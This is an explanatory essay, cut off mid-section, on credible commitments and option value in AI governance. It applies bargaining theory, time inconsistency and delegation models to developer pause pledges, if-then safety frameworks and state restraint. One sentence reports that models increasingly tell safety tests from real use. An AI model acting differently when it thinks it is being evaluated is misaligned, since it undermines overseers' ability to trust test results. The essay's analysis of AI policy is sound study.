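# Binding promises and freedom to change course in AI strategy

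## What is a credible commitment, and why would an AI plan need one?

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others expect its maker to carry out. The idea comes from economics and the study of bargaining, and it matters wherever one party must act now based on what it believes another will do later. For example, a bank lends because it expects repayment, and a state leaves its neighbour alone because it expects retaliation if it attacks. Plans for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) contain many such promises and threats. Companies have said that they will stop work on a model that proves too dangerous, and a government might threaten to punish a rival state for building one.

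The people who make these plans also want room to change them, since nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how dangerous it will be. A plan that keeps more than one course of action available for this reason is called a hedged strategy. It gives the planner option value, which is the value of being able to decide later with more information. But an option the planner keeps open looks to everyone else like a way out of the promise.

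### How giving up a choice can help

Much of the theory of credible commitment goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains that two parties need a promise whenever an agreement between them leaves one side an incentive to cheat. It also discusses threats of acts that would hurt both sides, such as a costly strike over a few cents an hour, which the threatener would not want to carry out once the threat had failed. Schelling distinguished these threats from warnings, since someone who says he will fight back against an attacker may only be reporting what he would want to do anyway. Promises and threats of this kind both need a commitment, which is a change in the maker's own position that binds it to act as it said. The commitment is credible if others believe the maker will do so, and they can believe this only if they see the change.

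Schelling gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows the buyer would go higher, and so won't believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Because $16,000 has become his real limit, the seller must either accept it or keep the house. The buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more because, as Schelling puts it, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

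The bet does not always work. If the seller never learns of it, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller might also find the third party and pay him a small sum to cancel the bet, leaving the buyer and seller to bargain as they did before it.

Binding oneself is useful for cooperation as well as for hard bargaining. Schelling pointed out that being open to lawsuits, though it looks like a burden, gives a company the power to make promises, since people will lend to it or sign contracts with it if they know they can sue it. The forum essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, which considers bargaining among future AI systems, notes that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone but also make threats more efficient. A planner may therefore have good reason to want a rival to be less credible.

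### Why a promise can stop being worth keeping

Promises can fail even when their makers are honest and well informed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, attributed this to time inconsistency, in which the action that was best to promise is no longer the best to carry out. In their simplest example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It could discourage building by announcing that it will never pay for dams and levees, but once houses stand there, protecting them is the better policy. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. A law against building would have avoided that cost. Patents pose a similar problem. Once an invention exists, the public does best if everyone may copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

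The general argument needs only two periods. Call x₁ what people do in the first period and π₂ the policy that the government chooses in the second. A government with discretion (freedom to choose the action when the time comes, without a prior rule) picks whichever π₂ is best given x₁, which is by then in the past. But people chose x₁ partly by guessing π₂, and only a plan made in advance can take that influence into account. The advance plan and the discretionary choice agree only if expected policy has no effect on what people do earlier, or if what they do earlier makes no difference to how well things turn out. Kydland and Prescott add that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for discretion to go wrong, because the result can be worse than under a good rule even when each decision is the best one available at its date.

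An AI pledge can run into the same problem. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, is considering a pledge to pause development if tests reveal a certain danger. That test result is the trigger for the pause. If others believe the pledge, the developer gains trust worth 5, perhaps because regulators leave it alone or customers prefer it. The developer would lose 8 by pausing, and the trigger has a 50% chance of occurring. Before the tests, the expected loss from pausing is half of 8, or 4, so being bound by the pledge is worth 5 − 4 = 1.

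If observers give their trust before the trigger fires, the developer already has the 5 when it decides whether to pause. Pausing would lose it 8 and carrying on would lose it nothing, so it carries on. Observers who foresee this give no trust, and the developer ends up with 0 when it could have had 1. A penalty for breaking the pledge solves the problem if it exceeds 8. The developer then prefers to pause, observers believe that it will, and it never incurs the penalty.

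The penalty has to exceed the full 8, not just the expected cost of 4, because the developer decides whether to pause after the trigger has fired. Even if observers could withdraw all the trust they had given, the developer would still break the pledge, since it would lose 5 and save 8. Another penalty, such as a lawsuit or a staff revolt, would have to make up the difference. If the trigger has more than a five-in-eight chance of firing, the expected cost of pausing exceeds 5, and the developer should not make the pledge.

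### Why planners keep their options open

A real developer does not know any of these numbers. Forecasts of the pace of AI alone differ by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared estimates of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. In early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. The most recent large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gave a median date of 2047 for a related milestone, 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagreed. The RAND team advised governments to prepare for several futures and to name in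 advance the observations that should make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own.

Evidence about danger arrives slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Safety tests have also become harder to trust because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

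It is also unclear how much a delay would improve safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines proposals that promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on the length of any delay. If safety research is productive, a short delay greatly reduces the risk and a developer can keep both promises. If it is unproductive, the developer may have to break one promise, either by extending the delay to stay under the ceiling or by accepting more risk to stay within the time limit.

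Competition can also make a credible commitment necessary. Huamani and Chan reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but the proposals their leaders floated that September depend on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on regulation. A company that pauses alone may do little except give its competitors the lead, even if pausing together would make sense.

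Many people in the AI industry have asked for the means to slow down without promising to use them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if needed, according to Fortune (2026). In June, the developer Anthropic had argued in a blog post that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Such an option could be very valuable, but regulators and competitors can't rely on it yet because nobody has said when they would use it.

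### If-then commitments

The if-then commitment is meant to supply that missing condition. It is a pledge to take a stated action if a stated condition holds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In its general form, if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can support the same pledge. The doubters expect it to require little of them beyond some testing.

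In Karnofsky's main example, the risk is that an AI model might stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons and so put such weapons within reach of many more people. The trigger, which he called a tripwire, is a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his notes, the rough figures are that the chance might be anything above 10 percent, and the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

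The mitigation requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing further development as the trigger comes near.

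Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would mean making and releasing a real weapon. Developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and they can leave a margin for error by acting while a model still seems somewhat short of the trigger. There was little enforcement in 2024, though some companies' policies mentioned informing the board and commissioning outside audits. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary pledges to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thought if-then commitments would eventually need to be backed by regulation.

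Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published fairly detailed frameworks of this type by the time he wrote. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The promise to stop was often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. No company scored above 50 percent, and eight scored 25 percent or less. Elon Musk's xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". Anthropic did commit to pausing the training of more capable models, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

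### Two ways to fail

The xAI wording shows how a plan can fail by leaving the company too much freedom. xAI keeps every choice for itself, including what counts as unjustifiable, so an outsider has no reason to expect a shutdown in any particular case. Discretion also weakens threats. Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement in carrying one out, because any loophole the other side can see makes the threat less believable.

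A plan can also fail because the commitment holds and forces the wrong action. Schelling described two bargainers who each sign and post a binding offer, not knowing the other has done the same. If the buyer has bound himself to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000, they lose a sale that both wanted. A frontier developer might likewise have to pause over a test result that later research shows to be harmless, or when pausing would leave a more reckless company in the lead. Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning.

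Protecting against one failure tends to reintroduce the other. Karnofsky suggested that early pledges might contain an escape clause, a term that permits departure from a commitment under stated conditions. A developer could stop complying if some actor outside the pledge came close to building more capable models. This addresses the problem of a reckless competitor, but it also releases the developer in the middle of a close race, when outsiders would most want the promise to hold. Someone also has to judge what counts as close. Kydland and Prescott similarly wanted rules that would be slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations", but did not say who would declare the emergency.

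### Who makes the commitment

A single company writes its own pledge and can usually rewrite it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that no company can credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. That is probably too strong, since a company can stake its own money or reputation, but the example of the pause shows that the stake would have to be large.

When a group of companies makes a commitment, each member's willingness to keep it depends partly on whether the others do. In 2024, sixteen companies announced that they would write safety frameworks and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within set thresholds. Each company was to set its own thresholds, with input from governments and others, so the sixteen had not agreed on a point at which all of them would stop.

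Governments can bind companies by law, with penalties that a company cannot waive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists principles for legislation and Anthropic's own voluntary steps under separate headings. A government has more trouble binding its successors. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government, and President Trump rescinded it.

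Commitments among states are even harder to enforce, because no authority can compel states to comply the way a court can compel companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that a state may sign an agreement and secretly continue the restricted work through classified programmes or private companies. Other states know this when they decide whether to sign.

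## When is a fixed rule better than a free hand?

A commitment, whether a company pledge or a treaty, removes some of its maker's freedom to respond to later news. Economists have worked out the benefit of that freedom and the harm it does when its holder has the wrong incentives. A fixed rule is better when the harm is larger than the benefit.

### What waiting is worth

The theory of option value began with land and forests. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when the decision was irreversible and nobody yet knew what the land would be worth if left alone. As Hanemann explains in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), they showed that preservation has an extra value, because the owner can still develop the land after learning more. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a Paris ring road that might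 destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI model, a step it can never reverse. Publishing is worth 10 if the model proves harmless and −6 if it proves dangerous, and the two are equally likely. Publishing today is therefore worth 2 on average, so a developer that looked only at the average would go ahead. If it first waits for a year of tests that show conclusively whether the model is dangerous, it will publish only if the model is harmless, which raises the average to half of 10, or 5. The option to wait is worth the difference of 3, because it avoids a loss of 6 half the time.

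Waiting usually has a cost as well. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) argues that an investor should go ahead only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of waiting for information. In the example, the developer should wait as long as the year's delay costs less than 3.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that in most business investments, firms cannot recover the money but can often delay spending it. He and Avinash Dixit spread the idea in a 1994 book. Pindyck also stressed the importance of stability and credibility for governments that want to encourage investment. If a government keeps its own options open, firms have a reason to delay investing.

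### When waiting is the irreversible choice

The argument for waiting applies to safety measures as well as to dangerous projects. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as when money goes into equipment with only one use. A government might therefore put off an expensive safety measure for the same reason it would put off a risky release.

Sometimes, though, delay is the irreversible step. If thieves copy a model's weights while a government is still deciding whether to require better security, no later rule will retrieve them. In the publishing example, suppose the year of tests reduces the payoff by 1 and the opportunity might disappear in the meantime, perhaps because a competitor publishes something better. Waiting is worth 5 times the chance that the opportunity survives, minus 1. If the chance of losing it is above 40 percent, the developer does better to publish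 now.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed, as Hanemann notes, that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Much of the evidence about AI comes only from building and testing models. When people can learn only by acting, a small reversible step, such as a release to a few hundred testers, may be better than either a full release or none. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised. That case fails, however, when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

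### The cost of a biased decision-maker

All of this assumes that whoever decides later will use the new information well. A developer might not, because it profits from an early release while others bear much of the risk, or because of time inconsistency.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) frames the problem as one between a principal, who sets the rules, and an agent, who knows more but is biased. The principal could leave an unbiased agent free to choose, and if it could see what the agent sees, it could write a rule that fixed the right action for every case. The choice between commitment and flexibility is hard when the agent has both a bias and private information.

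In a simple model, the right action is θ, the chosen action is d, and the loss from a mistake is (d − θ)², so doubling an error quadruples the loss. The best fixed rule sets d at the average of θ. Its expected loss is σ², the variance of θ, which measures how much the right action differs from case to case. An agent with a free hand and a bias of b responds fully to the facts but chooses θ − b, so its expected loss is b². The fixed rule is better when b² is larger than σ².

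### How long should a developer delay?

Suppose a regulator must decide how much control to take over the safety delay before an AI model's release. The right delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months. Only the developer knows the right delay, but it always wants to release the model 4 months sooner. If the right delay is 1 month, the developer would like to have released the model 3 months ago, and the closest it can come is to release it immediately.

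If the regulator fixes the delay at 6 months, the expected loss equals the variance. The variance of a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range is the square of the range's width divided by 12, so the expected loss is 12² ÷ 12 = 12.0.

With a free hand, the developer falls 4 months short whenever the right delay is more than 4 months. This happens 8 times in 12, and the squared error is 16 each time. When the right delay is less than 4 months, the developer does not delay at all, and the squared error averages 5.33. The expected squared error is therefore (8/12 × 16) + (4/12 × 5.33) = 12.4. The formula alone would give 16, but a delay cannot be negative, which limits some of the errors.

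Suppose the regulator sets a minimum of 4 months and leaves the developer free above it. The developer chooses more than 4 months only if the right delay is more than 8, which happens 4 times in 12, and the squared error is then 16 again. Otherwise it delays exactly 4 months. The right delay is then between 0 and 8 months, and the squared error averages 64 ÷ 12 = 5.33. The expected squared error is (4/12 × 16) + (8/12 × 5.33) = 8.9.

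The minimum delay works better than the free hand because it makes the developer wait longer in cases where it would otherwise end the delay much too early. It does harm only when the right delay is under 2 months. The minimum also works better than the fixed rule because the developer can still use what it knows when a long delay is needed. If the right delay is 12 months, the developer waits 8 months under the minimum but would wait only 6 under the fixed rule.

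Four months is also the best minimum available. A minimum of m months binds whenever the right delay is below m + 4, and the regulator should set m equal to the average right delay in those cases, which is (m + 4)/2. Solving for m gives 4. By the same reasoning, the best minimum for other biases up to 6 months equals the bias itself:

| Developer's bias | Fixed 6 months | Free hand | Best minimum |
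|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 months | 12.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 4 months | 12.0 | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| 6 months | 12.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |

At a bias of 6 months, the developer never wants to delay beyond the minimum, so the minimum becomes a fixed rule. Bengt Holmström's 1984 model of delegation, which has the same squared losses, constant bias and equally likely states, behaves the same way. As the agent's bias grows, its range of choice shrinks and finally disappears, as Anesi and Seidmann describe in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2009).

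Anesi and Seidmann show that the best rule is different when only a few answers could be right, because the principal may then want to forbid compromises. Their example is jurors who are unsure about a murder charge and might settle on manslaughter. Judges instruct them to convict of manslaughter only if they agree that the defendant committed it.

### Why minimums work more generally

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reached a similar result for a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. When planning ahead, the person values the outcome as θU(c) + W(k), where c is spending now, k is savings for later, U and W are the satisfaction each brings, and θ is how badly the person turns out to need money now. When the time comes to choose, the person values it as θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1, so savings count for less than they did in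 the plan. Only the person can observe θ, which has an upper limit. The plan can remove choices but cannot use fines or payments.

They found that the best plan makes everyone whose need is above a certain level save the same amount, as a minimum-savings rule does. People at the top of the range want to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify, so letting them choose only lets them give in to temptation. Likewise, in the delay example, when the right delay is under 4 months, the developer would like a delay of less than 0, which is never right. The minimum should rise as temptation grows.

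A minimum alone is the best plan only if the distribution of needs meets a further condition. Let F(θ) be the probability that the need is at most θ, and let f(θ) be the density, which measures how common needs close to θ are. The sum F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must never fall as θ rises towards the level at which the minimum binds. This means the density must not drop too steeply. A distribution with all needs equally likely easily meets the condition.

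Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the other results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that the best plan can include "money burning" (attaching a deliberate waste of resources to a choice) in cases where the original paper had ruled it out.

The mathematics is the same whatever the source of the bias. Amador and colleagues apply their model to parents and children, and to governments that overspend. For governments, the minimum becomes a cap on spending.

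### Paying to break the rule

If payments are possible, a rule can let the agent deviate for a fee. In a 1992 model by Susanne Lohmann, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker responds too little to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. Dismissal would be worth the penalty only after an extreme shock, so the banker then responds more strongly to avoid being dismissed. The model assumes that wages are already set when the shock arrives, and that the public knows how large the penalty would be. Under those assumptions, the best penalty is neither zero nor so high that the government would never accept it.

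In the delay example, the regulator could also fix the delay at 6 months but let the developer break the rule for a penalty of 48. The developer's loss is the square of the gap, in months, between the actual delay and the one it wants, and the penalty is in the same units. The developer will break the rule only if the right delay is under 3 months, and it then releases at once, which is closer to the right delay than 6 months would be. The squared error averages 3 in those cases and 9 in the rest, so the expected squared error is (3/12 × 3) + (9/12 × 9) = 7.5, less than with the 4-month minimum. The penalty has to be high, however. At a penalty of 4, the developer would break the rule whenever the right delay was under 8 months, and the expected squared error would be 12.9.

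In these figures, the penalty is a fine that society gets back. If society got nothing back, paying 48 a quarter of the time would add 12 to the expected cost, and the regulator would do better to allow no exit. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) makes the same point about currencies. A good escape clause has to punish the policymaker but no one else, for instance through a salary cut that goes to the government's budget.

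Even the right price for using an escape clause may not prevent a bad outcome. In Obstfeld's model of a fixed exchange rate, workers who expect a devaluation demand higher wages. This lowers employment and gives the government a stronger reason to devalue, so the expectation can be self-fulfilling. Depending on what workers expect, the same escape clause can lead to the best outcome or to one far worse than under a permanently fixed rate. The delay example leaves out such expectations, but they could matter among AI developers. If rivals expected a company to buy its way out of a delay, they might speed up, giving that company more reason to leave.

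Halac and Yared replace the price with an audit. The agent can act freely within a limit, or ask for an audit that reveals the facts and then take the right action. They find this rule is best when the cost of an audit is low enough, though the principal should never audit every case. In the delay example, suppose an audit costs 4 and the developer may request one when the right delay is under 2 months. Adding this option to the 4-month minimum reduces the expected cost from 8.9 to 8.0.

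Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan observed in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (1992) that severe consequences for abandoning a rule also make policymakers slower to commit to it. Waiting may be reasonable, because a government that keeps its discretion today can still commit later. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, modelled a government that sees each year's economic shock before deciding whether to bind itself permanently to zero inflation. In their numerical example, permanent zero inflation is better than permanent discretion, but the government should still put off committing when the shock is large, which happens in about 30 percent of years. If the variance of the shocks is 10 percent higher, the share rises to about 35 percent.

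The case for waiting to commit depends on the commitment still being available next year on the same terms. But if an AI developer waits until a valuable model is nearly ready, its investors may no longer accept a pledge.

### Where AI strains the assumptions

These models take probabilities as given that nobody knows for AI. Suppose the regulator believes the right delay is between 0 and 12 months, but the true range is 0 to 24. The expected loss from the fixed 6-month delay rises from 12 to 84, while the loss from a free hand rises only to 14.2 and the loss from the 4-month minimum only to 12.4. Four months is still the best minimum, because the best minimum depends only on cases where the right delay is short. A regulator who is unsure how long a delay might need to be therefore has a strong reason to set a minimum instead of an exact figure.

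Other mistakes about the probabilities could reverse the advice. Amador and colleagues consider needs with no upper limit, where the chance of a need greater than θ is proportional to 1/θ^α. If β is 0.75, the best plan gives people no choice when α is 4 or more, and complete freedom when α is even slightly below 4. Planners could hardly estimate α that precisely for events that have never happened.

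People also disagree about how biased AI developers are. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, studied an economy in which farsighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. She found that a simple rule is worth having if short-sighted governments are likely enough, because a well-designed rule restrains them a good deal and barely affects farsighted ones. In the delay example, the 4-month minimum reduces the loss by 3.6 if the developer has the 4-month bias and increases it by 1.8 if the developer has none. The minimum is therefore worthwhile if the chance of bias is above one in three.

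Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, asked whether a principal who does not know the agent's bias should offer a choice of rules, so that different agents pick different ones. If the principal is averse enough to large errors, a single cap for everyone is best. But the principal still has to know whether to set a minimum or a maximum. If fear of blame made a developer want 4 months more than is right, a 4-month minimum would never bind, and the regulator would need a maximum.

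Squared losses are the hardest assumption to defend, because they count a release 3 months too early as no worse than one 3 months too late, although the early release might cause a catastrophe. If early errors count four times as much as late ones, the best minimum in the example rises from 4 months to 8. The developer would never choose a longer delay than that, so the rule would leave it no freedom in practice. If the possible harm has no upper limit, the expected loss can be infinite under all three arrangements, in which case the formula cannot rank them. The planner would then have to cap the loss or use a different test, such as a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe.

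## What makes a promise hard to break?

The rules in the delay example worked because a regulator could enforce them. States, and companies that make voluntary pledges, must find another way to ensure that they lose something if they break a promise. Most research on how to do this comes from the study of crises between states.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a leader to show that a threat is serious. Tying hands means creating a penalty that the leader faces only if he backs down. The usual example is an audience cost, which voters or others impose on a leader who abandons a public commitment. Sinking costs means spending resources now that the leader cannot recover whatever happens. Mobilising troops is the standard example, although it also ties hands to some extent. Martin (2010), in *International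 Institutions*, describes the first as commitment and the second as signalling. Sinking costs reveals what a leader already wants but, unlike tying hands, does not change what he will want to do later.

In Fearon's model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants, such as territory, and only the defender knows how much he values it. He chooses how large a signal to send. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if he does, the defender either fights or gives way.

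Suppose the territory's value to the defender is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. He would win a war half the time, and fighting would reduce his payoff by 20, so a defender who is free to choose fights only if the territory is worth more than 40 to him. Suppose also that 40 percent of challengers will attack even if they are sure he will fight, and the rest only if they expect him to give way.

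A sunk cost of 24 makes the threat credible. A bluffer gains only if the signal scares off the challenger, which happens 60 percent of the time. A bluffer who values the territory at 40 therefore gains 24 on average, just enough to cover the sunk cost, and anyone who values it at less would lose on average.

When a defender ties his hands, a penalty of 15 for backing down is enough. Every defender who values the territory at more than 10 now makes the threat, because he will usually keep the territory and lose nothing. If the challenger attacks anyway, the defender fights, because the war would hurt him less than the penalty.

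| | Sunk cost of 24 | Tied hands, penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who make the threat | 60% | 90% |
| Defender's average payoff | 14.4 | 32.4 |
| Chance of war overall | 24% | 36% |
| Chance of war once a challenge comes | 38% | 78% |

These figures follow the pattern Fearon found. Leaders do better on average with tied hands, because they lose nothing when a threat works, but they also run a greater risk of war. The extra wars involve defenders who value the territory at between 10 and 40. They would have given way if they had not tied their hands, but their threat has made retreating worse for them than fighting.

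In the model, nobody bluffs with either kind of signal. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders often make vague threats and later back down, which the model does not predict. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states have mostly avoided tying their hands since 1945 because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and that they prefer sunk costs, which leave them free to stay out. Reiter limits this claim to commitments to go to war, and expects people to tie their hands more readily where inflexibility is less dangerous. A company that pledges to pause might lose a great deal of money if the pledge turns out to be a mistake, but it would not usually risk nuclear war.

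### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two signals differ in when the maker bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the maker does. Earlier research had named only two of the four possible combinations. Quek's other two are installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the maker does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. The maker bears reducible costs now but can recover them by doing as it said. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but would suffer less damage in a later war.

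In December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, each of whom read about only one. In the scenario, Country X threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. The signal's cost to X is 0, 2 or 10, where 10 means extremely costly. Respondents rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The table gives their average ratings beside an AI example of each kind.

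| Kind of cost | AI example | Rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | A developer pays for a large safety study and gives away the results | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | It signs a ten-year contract, with no right to cancel, to fund an outside testing institute | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | It deposits $1 billion with a third party, which returns the money only if the developer keeps its pledge to pause | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
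| Tied hands | It agrees to pay $1 billion if it carries on after the trigger has fired | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

When the cost was low, only reducible costs made the threat more believable. Low costs of the other three kinds did not help, perhaps because a half-hearted signal suggests weak resolve. High costs clearly helped for every kind except installments, where the difference from a free threat could be due to chance. People may discount future costs, or doubt that whoever made the threat will keep paying them.

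The ratings are more useful for comparing costs within a row than for ranking the four kinds. A threat that costs nothing should be equally believable however it is described, but the ratings for such threats range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have affected the answers. Respondents were also judging threats between imaginary countries. Still, a developer has a practical reason to prefer the deposit to the penalty, because it hands over the money in advance and nobody needs to wonder whether it will pay.

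### Do audiences punish a broken commitment?

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises because leaders who fear them will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so the punishment will rarely happen. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) avoided this problem by embedding experiments in public opinion surveys. Respondents read a randomly assigned version of a hypothetical crisis in which the leader either stayed out or made a threat and then backed down. The difference in approval between the two groups measures the audience cost. Tomz found such costs under a wide range of conditions, and they were larger when the leader escalated further before backing down. When asked for their reasons, respondents tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

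One objection, made in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), is that people dislike inconsistency in politicians on any subject, so the experiments may show little about concern for the country's reputation abroad. This matters less to someone who wants to make a promise credible, because a penalty for breaking the promise works whatever people's motive for imposing it.

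A more serious doubt is whether the penalty exists outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for it in crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of it. They classified U.S. crises by how clear the threat was, surveyed those involving other democracies, and studied in detail several that should have fit the theory. Britain's ultimatum over the Suez Canal in 1956 was the clearest case. The government backed down, and they found that the public did not punish it.

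Snyder and Borghard concluded that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs appeared, they were a secondary influence, and the public had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. An older example is the Fashoda crisis of 1898. Britain seemed to commit itself against France by publishing its diplomatic correspondence, but the British public was already furious about French encroachment on the Nile.

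Defenders of the theory reply that the strongest audience costs are invisible because they stop leaders from making empty threats. Snyder and Borghard accept that this happens to some extent, but note that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can see what follows. They also suspect that a survey draws more attention to the broken threat than ordinary news coverage would. The survey experiments probably measure a real dislike of broken threats, but one that other considerations can easily outweigh.

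### Changing course and explaining why

New information can make a commitment easier to break. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz gave American respondents scenarios in which a president makes a threat and does not follow through. In a 2009 draft of their 2012 study, they reported that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis, especially when he can point to new information that made backing down prudent. Snyder and Borghard give a real example in which the Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it fighter aircraft.

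This helps a planner who has an honest reason to change course, but it also weakens the original commitment. In the pause example, the developer keeps its pledge only if the expected penalty for breaking it is more than 8. Suppose the penalty is 10, but the public waives it when convinced that new evidence has made the pause unnecessary. A developer with no such evidence will still break the pledge if its chance of being believed is above 20 percent, because the expected penalty is then less than 8. If the chance is 50 percent, the penalty would have to be more than 16 to deter it. The planner can make a smaller penalty sufficient by making false excuses easier to detect, for instance by publishing in advance what evidence would justify a change.

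Even a well-explained reversal might make later promises less credible, though political scientists disagree about how much. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by the opponent's current power and interests, and pay little attention to its past behavior. In Berlin, one of his cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave and let each one pass. Press found that American and British officials nonetheless took Khrushchev's threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear power grew.

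Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that a state's reputation affects whether anyone challenges it. By the time a crisis begins, the challenger has already taken that reputation into account, so crises are the wrong place to look for its effects. Using statistics on international disputes, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to be challenged afterwards.

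The two findings are compatible, since officials in a crisis may reasonably focus on whatever is new. If so, a frontier developer that abandons a pledge should expect the damage to come later, when regulators or rivals decide whether to rely on its next pledge. The developer could limit the damage with a good explanation if it persuades them that it changed course only because of the evidence.

### Could the United States promise restraint?

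Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examined a promise that would be unusually hard to make credible. Suppose the United States seems likely to build AI so powerful that it could get its way against any other state indefinitely, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. A rival that feared for its survival might go to war to prevent this, or threaten to sabotage the project. Patell and Guest asked how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" other states, meaning to use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They think a credible promise would serve the United States' own interests, because it would make a very destructive war less likely.

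In an adaptation of Fearon's model to this situation, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it.

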